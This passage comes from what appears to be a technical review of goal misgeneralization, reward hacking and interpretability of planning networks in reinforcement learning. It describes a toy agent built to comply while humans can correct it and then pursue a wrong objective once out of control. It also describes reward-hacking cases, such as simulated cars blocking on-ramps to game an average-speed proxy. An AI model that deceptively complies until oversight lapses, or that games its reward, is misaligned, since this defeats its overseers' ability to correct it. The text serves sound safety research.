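Most real tasks have no such algorithm, so a program has to estimate the best possible return, for instance from the highest return the agent has achieved. With that estimate, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. Where chests are rare, the agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the program underestimates the best possible return and therefore the regret. The approach also assumes that the revealing levels are available for training and that the reward is correct on them, which may be least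 likely in the unusual situations that matter.

### Which feature becomes the aim

The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line seemed to be guided more by colour than by shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a simpler explanation. The game shrinks the screen to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and moved them to a 5 × 5 maze where both stayed visible, but the first agent they trained there still preferred the gem.

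They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it, while others still went for the gem.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. If it uses the red grid, it detects the yellow gem but not a green line. If it uses the green grid, it detects both, and the line has the familiar shape. Both methods work equally well in training, and the random seed determines which one the agent learns. This explanation is incomplete, because in a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted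 for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who trained and tested a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed this behavior.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such preferences can be predicted from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of them then trained on a second object, giving 108 agents in all. In each test, the agent chose between two objects, either of which could have a colour or shape it had never seen. There were 276 such pairs, with 100 attempts at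 each.

The agents were largely consistent in choosing between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted to three quarters of the data. The scores correctly predicted the object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of what seemed to happen with the gem. The images were larger here and the objects different, and no experiment has isolated which change matters. Convolutional networks, the image-processing kind used here, are also known to favour shape in other settings.

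Agents trained on one goal and then on a second still valued features that only the first goal had. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more during the second round of training, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it would have without the shared feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has one weight per feature. An object's value is the sum of the weights for its colour and its shape, and training on an object changes the weights until its value reaches a target. In the simplest version, both weights start at 0, both change equally fast, and the target is 1:

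| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

After the first stage on red crosses, a red diamond is already worth 0.5, so the second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, and half of that goes to red. The agent learns to reach red diamonds but still prefers a red cross when both are available. If it trains on red diamonds first, it prefers them instead.

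In the full model, some features can change faster than others, and training on one feature can alter the value of another. It has 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, including those that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent had a single random seed. Since the seed alone could change preferences in the earlier experiments, the model is better evidence about the average effect of a training history than about any one agent.

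### An agent that plans with its own model of the loss

In these experiments, researchers inferred the learned aim from behaviour, but a toy agent from 2022 had its aim in a separate part that its designer could plot. The forum post *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* describes this agent, which starts at (0,0) on a grid. The designer wants it to climb as high as possible while staying near the diagonal line y = x. The agent should minimise a loss equal to the squared distance from that line, minus the height y.

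All training took place at heights of 5 or less. From a height of 6, the designer treated the agent as being out of human control. A simple agent that looked one step ahead and learned from an explicit reward more or less followed the diagonal to (10,10). The more elaborate agent had four special features:

- It looked up to 12 steps ahead, with γ = 0.9.
- It had a perfect model of its world, including when people could control it and how training would change its weights.
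- It planned with its own learned model of the loss, not with the true loss.
- Many of its weight updates came from simulated experience.

This agent stayed close to the diagonal until it was out of control, then climbed away from the diagonal. Its learned loss differed greatly from the true loss, especially far from the region where it had trained.

A simple formula shows how that can happen. If distance from the diagonal is measured as the difference between the coordinates, the true loss is (x − y)² − y. The formula x − 2y gives the same number at every point on the diagonal, so an agent trained only there could not tell the formula from the true loss. At (5,10), though, the true loss is 25 − 10 = 15, while the formula gives −15. A planner using the formula would rate (5,10) above (10,10), where both give −10, and would always prefer to move up and to the left. The toy agent's learned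 loss also fell in those directions. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that although giving a built-in planner a learned model of the objective avoids some problems, training data cannot determine that model in situations they don't cover.

The learned loss doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour. From the beginning, the loss favoured leaving the diagonal, but the agent stayed near the diagonal while under control and never went left, even afterwards. The post connects the agent's behaviour under control with a prediction from alignment theory that a capable system with the wrong aim would comply for as long as people could still correct it.

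The original result also depended partly on a bug. While the agent was simulating the future, the program allowed it to adjust its model of the loss, so it could reduce the predicted loss without changing its behaviour. After the author fixed this, 20 runs with different seeds produced these results:

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Plainly unaligned, or did not climb far | 7 |
| Changed course once out of control | 2 |
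| Mostly aligned | 6 |
| Pretty much fully aligned | 5 |

The two runs that changed course did so less dramatically than the original agent. The largest group combines two kinds of failure, since an agent that barely climbs may have the right goal but lack the skill to pursue it.

One commenter found it hard to draw conclusions because the post didn't make clear the training set-up or which parts of the agent were learned and which were hand-written. Another noticed that even the simple agent sometimes went straight up, depending on the seed. The author guessed that training had fallen slightly short in those runs. If so, some of the elaborate agent's bad runs may have the same cause. Checking this would require the simple agent's results on the same 20 seeds.

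The author built the agent in about four hours, compared it to a grainy photo of a monster, and did not claim it was realistic. The agent does show that a planner can do well in training with a loss model that is badly wrong elsewhere. But it is weak evidence that training would produce such an agent on its own, because the author supplied both the planning and the knowledge of when control would end.

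### Goals or habits?

The CoinRun agent may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or just a habit of running right. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objective that bear on this question. A system's *behavioural objective* is the reward an observer would infer from watching it. Anything has one in a trivial sense, even a bottle cap. A *mesa-objective* exists only if the system uses it to search for plans.

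Langosco and colleagues proposed a test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares how probable a path would be if the system were heading for some particular square with how probable it would be if the system had only fixed reactions. They applied the test to paths they had generated with simple rules on a 20 × 20 grid. A path that went efficiently to the goal's old position was several million times more probable if the system was heading for a square than if it had only fixed reactions. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, fixed reactions were the better explanation by about 14 to 1.

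The test thus separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but it allows only fixed reactions that depend solely on the kind of square directly ahead. An agent following a table with one arrow for each square would take the same paths as a planner, and the test would classify it as goal-directed. For the grid with the wall, such a table needs only 31 arrows.

Another CoinRun experiment suggests that the agent acted out of habit. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. If the agent had been seeking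 the states its critic rated highest, it would have stopped or turned back. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so no single goal describes both.

A policy may be able to finish a CoinRun level just by moving right and jumping over obstacles. Success in the maze with cheese is harder to explain with such a simple rule, because the route to the top right corner often leads down or left first. A memorised series of turns would fail, since every maze is new. But the hand-coded flooding network described earlier can solve new mazes without comparing plans. Brown and Young's results are also ambiguous. One would expect consistent preferences from an agent with goals, but their model reproduces these preferences with a sum of feature weights, which could equally describe a habit of approaching anything that looks familiar enough.

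Part of the dispute is about what counts as an optimizer. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A commenter on *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, who believed they had written that sentence, said they now considered this a matter of definition. They said an agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably be called an optimizer even if it contains no explicit search.

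Whether an agent has a goal or only a collection of habits affects what it is likely to do next, even though either could make it run past the coin. A network that searches for ways to achieve its aim may find new ones when the usual route is blocked or when it gains new abilities, and Langosco and colleagues worry most about this kind of competent pursuit. A collection of habits is more likely to break down. Observers can rule out particular habits by changing the level, but a rich enough set of habits can match a planner on every level they try.

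## What value signals are found inside trained planning networks

Researchers with access to the network can examine its *activations*, the numbers its units compute while it runs, as well as the agent's moves. If some of these activations encode ratings of states or moves, researchers can compare those ratings with the training reward.

### Reading a value and changing it

Researchers often look for value signals with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are trained to predict some quantity, such as the number of moves to the goal. If the probe also predicts well in new situations, the activations contain that information in a simple form, but the network may not be using it.

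Suppose the seven-unit network for the walled grid returned only p, the grid distance, and left out q, the extra distance the wall adds. A probe that adds p and q would still give the correct real distance on all 32 squares, but the agent would follow the grid distance and get stuck at (3,3).

A probe can also calculate the distance itself. If a network has one unit for each square, active only when the agent is there, a probe can use each square's real distance as the weight for its unit. The probe then gives every distance perfectly, even though the network records only the agent's position. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on the raw input and check that the first one does better.

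Researchers test whether a quantity affects behaviour by *intervening*, which means changing some activations while the network runs and checking whether its choices change as predicted. In the seven-unit network that does not use q, adding 4 to q at (3,3) has no effect, while adding 4 to p there makes the agent leave. A good test also includes random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter a network's behaviour.

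In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between what a probe could read from an agent's activations and what the agent did. The agents were three language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, moving on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. Each agent saw only the adjacent squares but kept a record of those it had seen earlier. The probe used the model's activations just before each move to rank the four directions by the length of the shortest remaining route on the map revealed so far.

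In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also did well where the agent had to go around a known obstacle and the grid distance favoured the wrong move.

Luo and colleagues then tried to correct the choices by editing the activations. Moving the activations along the probe's direction, just far enough to change the probe's output, had little effect. They had more success when they compared activations for pairs of maps in which one square was either open or blocked, to see how the activations normally change when the values of the moves change. Edits based on these differences made the better move more likely, mainly in the later layers, while random edits of the same size did not do so consistently.

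When the researchers applied these edits throughout each attempt, the weakest model reached the goal on 30 of 100 maps instead of 14. The other two models succeeded on six and nine more maps than before, so chance may explain part of their improvement.

### A maze network that marks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' corner-seeking maze agents, which was trained on mazes with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights and arranges its activations in *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected each of these channels and found eleven whose numbers are strongly positive where the cheese is.

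To test these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. They did this in 200 mazes and looked at the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but not only through it.

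A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, move probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues point out that this average does not distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding square and ignored the real cheese, but this worked less well when the square was far from the route to the top right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step of walking straight to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, it was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all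 eleven edited. At those rates, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The eleven channels mark a location rather than rating the squares on the way there, as a value function would. In another experiment consistent with this, Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between this layer's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted it while the agent ran. In most of the mazes they show, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent choose the cheese more often, as it might have if these activations encoded how much reward the cheese was worth.

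The evidence for a distance proxy in this agent comes from its choices. In about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

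Suppose the cheese is twelve steps from the fork in two mazes, but in one of them it is just behind a wall. According to this model, the agent is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall. A perfect agent would consider only the number of steps, since that determines how much the discount reduces the reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than the evidence for steps. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the two distances to the cheese usually rise and fall together. Mini and colleagues report that the sign of the effect never changed when they used random subsets of six distances, but the sign is reversed in their table for all six. They also checked 13 networks whose training mazes had larger or smaller regions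 for the cheese. More steps made the cheese less attractive in all 13, while a greater straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about the straight-line distance. Nobody has shown that the network computes it. The statistical model summarises choices but does not show what produces them, and the same is true of the scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' preferences.

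### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

Researchers have found something closer to a value in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before every move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, and trained it only on reward.

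Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such a network. They trained one probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves that the board does not directly show.

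Bush and colleagues drew all the predictions for a board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The predictions became more accurate over these passes, as one would expect if the network were improving a plan.

The intervention used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. It added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the probe's direction for the desired move to the activations at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. In levels where a box could take either route, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, and random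 changes in 4% to 32%.

Probing seems easier to automate than intervention experiments. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI research agents the same question and a trained Sokoban network, but not the published findings. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did better on the probing results than on the interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The agents had no web access. Their underlying models may have seen the published paper in training, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the score, because other research systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19%.

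Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and classed 59 as *path channels*. In a typical path channel, a high number on a square means a box there will later move in that channel's direction, such as right. Other path channels represent the agent's movements in the same way or combine several directions.

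Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channel labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%. They also changed activations to make the agent take a different move. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on probes. For the agent's movement, the figures were 53% and 21%. They argue that the probes did worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

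The network builds the plan with *kernels*, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent put the first few steps of a path next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
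3. Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into one, the negative numbers spread back along the path and erase its last steps, which gives another route the chance to grow.
4. Where two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections between the competing channels, and both routes remained active. They also found path channels, extending kernels and signs of the competition in four more networks they trained from different random seeds.

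The procedure resembles the hand-coded maze network, in which two floods spread until they meet. The hand-coded network also records distance, as the time since each square was flooded. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of distance in the activations that compete to become the plan.

### A value without a step cost

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to action values. Targets add positive numbers to the channels and obstacles add negative ones. These numbers spread along the paths, and the network uses them to choose between directions. The training reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. Under that reward, a longer path should get a lower value, but the path channels do not lower the value for length.

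The network still usually pushes boxes along the shortest path, because it takes whichever path connects first, and shorter paths normally connect sooner. If paths grew by one square at each end per pass, a path of 7 squares would connect after four passes and one of 13 squares after seven. By the seventh pass, the shorter path would have suppressed the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues separated the effect of a path's length from the effect of how much of it was missing, using a level with paths of 7 and 13 squares from a box to its target. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving out two squares of each. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation, and the network chose it. When they left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter. Its choice therefore depended on how much of each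 path was missing, not on total length.

This test used one level and an artificial starting memory, so it shows how the choice works but not how often the agent takes a needlessly long route in normal play. The path signal may also depend partly on length. On boards much larger than those in training, the activations fade as a path grows, and the original network cannot maintain a path beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Fading should also weaken a long path competing with a short one, although the test with 13 squares did not show this.

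Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference from the training reward benign. In their test level, the six extra squares would reduce the reward by 0.6, while finishing a normal training level with four boxes gives 14 before step penalties. The network probably gained little in training from a separate penalty for length, because on the small training boards the path that connected first was nearly always short enough. The straight-line kernels might sometimes favour a long path with few turns over a shorter one with many. The network has unexplained quirks of this kind. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change which plan it picks without improving the plan.

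The network may have information about path length that it does not use when choosing between two paths. It also estimates the total reward to come, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, a probe could read the plan's length from the same activations that the network uses to choose a path.

The agent often walks in a circle before its first push, which gives the network more passes to work out a plan. Each extra step lowers the reward by 0.1, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the 10 for finishing by more than one percentage point. Extra steps are therefore not by themselves a sign that the step penalty is missing.

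### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their network settles whether agents can be mesa-optimizers, which Hubinger and colleagues define as requiring both a search and an internal objective. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a looser definition of a mesa-optimizer, under which a trained model only has to carry out an optimisation of its own, for instance by planning, instead of memorising a good output for each situation.

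The network clearly meets the looser definition. It works out routes on boards it has never seen, holds incompatible routes at the same time, drops blocked ones and follows the one that remains. The evidence goes well beyond the agent's success at the game, since interventions on particular steps of the procedure changed the plans accordingly.

It is harder to say whether the network has an internal objective. The best candidate is the strength of a path's activations, because the strongest path wins. But this strength depends on how recently the path connected and how many turns it has, as well as how good it is. The network also has a built-in bias in ties, such as favouring down over right. The same activations record the plan, help it grow and determine whether it survives, so there is no separate score to identify as the objective. The slides use a more tentative phrase than the paper,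 "sort of a value function".

An objective arguably does not have to be stored separately. In the Sokoban network, targets attract paths and walls repel them, and together these effects produce a search for an open route from each box to a target. Most of the interventions on this network changed its plans or the connections that build them. Editing the channels that mark the targets would test more directly whether the same machinery can serve a different goal. If the network then planned good routes to the false targets, that would be strong evidence of a search that takes its goal as an input. The edits to the maze agent's cheese channels were a test of this kind and partly succeeded, but researchers have not described how that network plans its routes.

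This objective covers only the route of one box at a time, but solving a level also depends on the order in which the agent moves the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch, so they have not ruled out that a penalty for each step affects that decision.

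## How stronger optimisation changes the gap

A designer can make an agent optimise the same proxy more strongly by training it for longer, giving it a larger network or letting it search deeper. This sometimes moves the agent closer to the intended goal and sometimes further from it.

On the grid with the wall, suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9. The designer again mixes a share of value into the reward, this time 20%. From (5,3), next to the goal, entering the goal earns 0.8 and pushing against the wall earns 0.2. An agent that plans one move ahead enters the goal. An agent that plans two moves ahead chooses to push once and then enter, which earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. The push leaves it on the same square, so it makes the same plan each time and never enters the goal.

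Deeper search had the opposite effect for the agent stuck behind the wall at (3,3), because its reward was right and only its rating of the final square was wrong. Most of the theory is instead about agents that add up a faulty reward.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

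J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected discounted total. If there are no such policies, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent can never lose true reward by improving its proxy score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If the designer also gives nothing for the bedroom, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

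The milder omission also becomes hackable once the robot can randomise its choices. If it cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, the proxy score and the value to the owner are both 0.6. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, the proxy score drops to 0.5, but the value to the owner rises to 1.5.

The main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. In any task with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over this set only if either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

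A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function has one direction in which the total rises fastest. The directions for the proxy and the true reward are u and v, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. A small move along u − v raises the proxy total and lowers the true total, both in proportion to 1 − cos θ. Such a move is always available from a policy that gives every action some probability, so only θ = 0 prevents the proxy total from rising while the true total falls. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward keeps θ at 0 because it adds the same amount to every policy's total.

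The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank every policy as the true reward does. Some infinite sets also allow such a proxy. But the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, because an agent can still vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction.

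This is a very strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues note that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Suppose the proxy penalises the agent on the grid at every step by its grid distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9. Going from the start to (3,3) and pushing against the wall forever scores −30, while a 14-move tour through both left-hand corners that ends at the goal scores −39.5. The true reward is higher for the tour, so the proxy is hackable. Yet the policy with the highest proxy score takes a shortest path to the goal.

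### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In an early experiment on reward hacking, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several simulated tasks and linked hacking to how powerfully an agent optimises. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising these proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some plots, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the collapse.

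*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this shape with the same geometry of visit counts. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. An agent that improves its proxy score as fast as possible moves straight through the solid in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the true reward may then fall.

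A simplified case with two numbers shows the turn. A robot cleans a share x of a floor, from 0 to 1, and spreads an amount y of polish, from 0 to 3. The designer rewards shine, x + y, but the owner cares about 2x − y, because polish makes the floor slippery. Starting from nothing, the robot raises the proxy fastest by increasing x and y equally:

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
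|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole floor clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All the polish used | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Once the floor is clean, the robot can raise its score only by adding polish.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The designer must know an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. After each turn, the designer divides the proxy gain per unit of distance by the gain in the steepest possible direction, and stops if the result is below sin θ. In the example, this ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. The real angle is about 72°, whose sine is 0.95, so the rule stops the robot when the floor is clean. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 30°, whose sine is 0.5, would let it continue to −1.

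The rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle, so it may stop too soon for the actual one. If the owner slightly liked polish and valued the result at 2x + 0.5y, stopping at the same point would give 2.5, while using all the polish would give 3.5.

To see how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small tasks, including grids, trees and random transition rules, and paired randomly chosen rewards with proxies at various distances from them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The drop was less severe for short-sighted agents, although short-sightedness can also keep an agent from reaching the goal, as the distance charge did at the wall. The 19.3% figure depends on the random rewards, so it is weak evidence about proxies that people design. The experiments also did not involve neural networks. A program calculated the action values,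 and the researchers varied optimisation pressure by changing how random the policy was.

Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of task. In the tasks with random transition rules, the average loss was about 10% and the median only 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

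A designer usually picks a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen or can imagine. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They choose a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require a positive correlation r between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

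They consider the earlier definition too restrictive because, in their summary, an unhackable proxy has to be a scaled copy of the true reward. Shaped copies also qualify. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the newer definition as less strict, and proves that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense. The distance charge on the grid at γ = 0.9 is not hackable in this sense either, because its best policy is also the best for the true reward.

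A proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward overall and still correlate negatively with it where the agent ends up. If the proxy is minus the grid distance, the true reward is minus the real distance, and the reference policy visits all 32 squares equally often, the correlation is 0.88. But on the five squares of column 3, beside the wall, where the greedy agent gets stuck, the correlation is −1, because each step there that shortens the grid distance lengthens the real one.

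Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. To see why it holds, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Then

P = rT + e

where e is an error that averages 0 under the reference policy and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise P by raising T, or by seeking out situations where e is large. How much it can gain from e depends on how far its visits differ from the reference policy's. Let w be how many times as often it visits a situation, and let χ² be the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. The gain from e is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

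gain in T ≥ (1/r) × [gain in P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

If the bracket is positive, the new policy must beat the reference policy. The designer can therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting unfamiliar situations. In practice, a second network estimates how much more often the agent visits each situation than the reference policy does.

Language-model training already uses a related penalty, which keeps the model's word choices close to those of an earlier version. In longer tasks, similar choices can lead to very different situations. In one simulated task, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising the difference in visited states prevented this, but penalising the difference in doses didn't.

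The table shows the median true reward over five runs. For each task it gives the best result from several kinds of penalty, and higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
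| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language-model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

The first three tasks come from Pan and colleagues. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. These runs compare the same proxy with and without a penalty, so they do not show how the damage varies with an agent's capability.

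The penalty can prevent much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, training with the penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with more than four fifths for traffic and insulin. The table also uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer could not normally measure.

The guarantee covers little behaviour that is unusual for the reference policy, even if that behaviour is good. On the grid, a policy that spent all its time on one square would have a χ² of 31, so its proxy reward would have to be more than 2.7 standard deviations above average for the guarantee to cover it. The highest proxy reward on the grid, at the goal, is only 1.9 standard deviations above average. If the reference policy never gets past the wall, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that does.

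### The argument that capability leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extreme case in which the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy exactly. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it.

The paper compares two levels of performance. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained network, which does little good or harm. V̄ is the best expected true reward from a perfect optimiser whose objective is unrelated to those wishes. The paper treats V̄ as much lower than V₀, because a powerful agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary aim. It defines a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold V† between the two.

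To keep performance above V†, the proxy has to contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's wishes:

(1/α) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the optimiser pursues the unrelated objective. The function D measures how different two probabilities are: D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. α is the highest attainability of any outcome.

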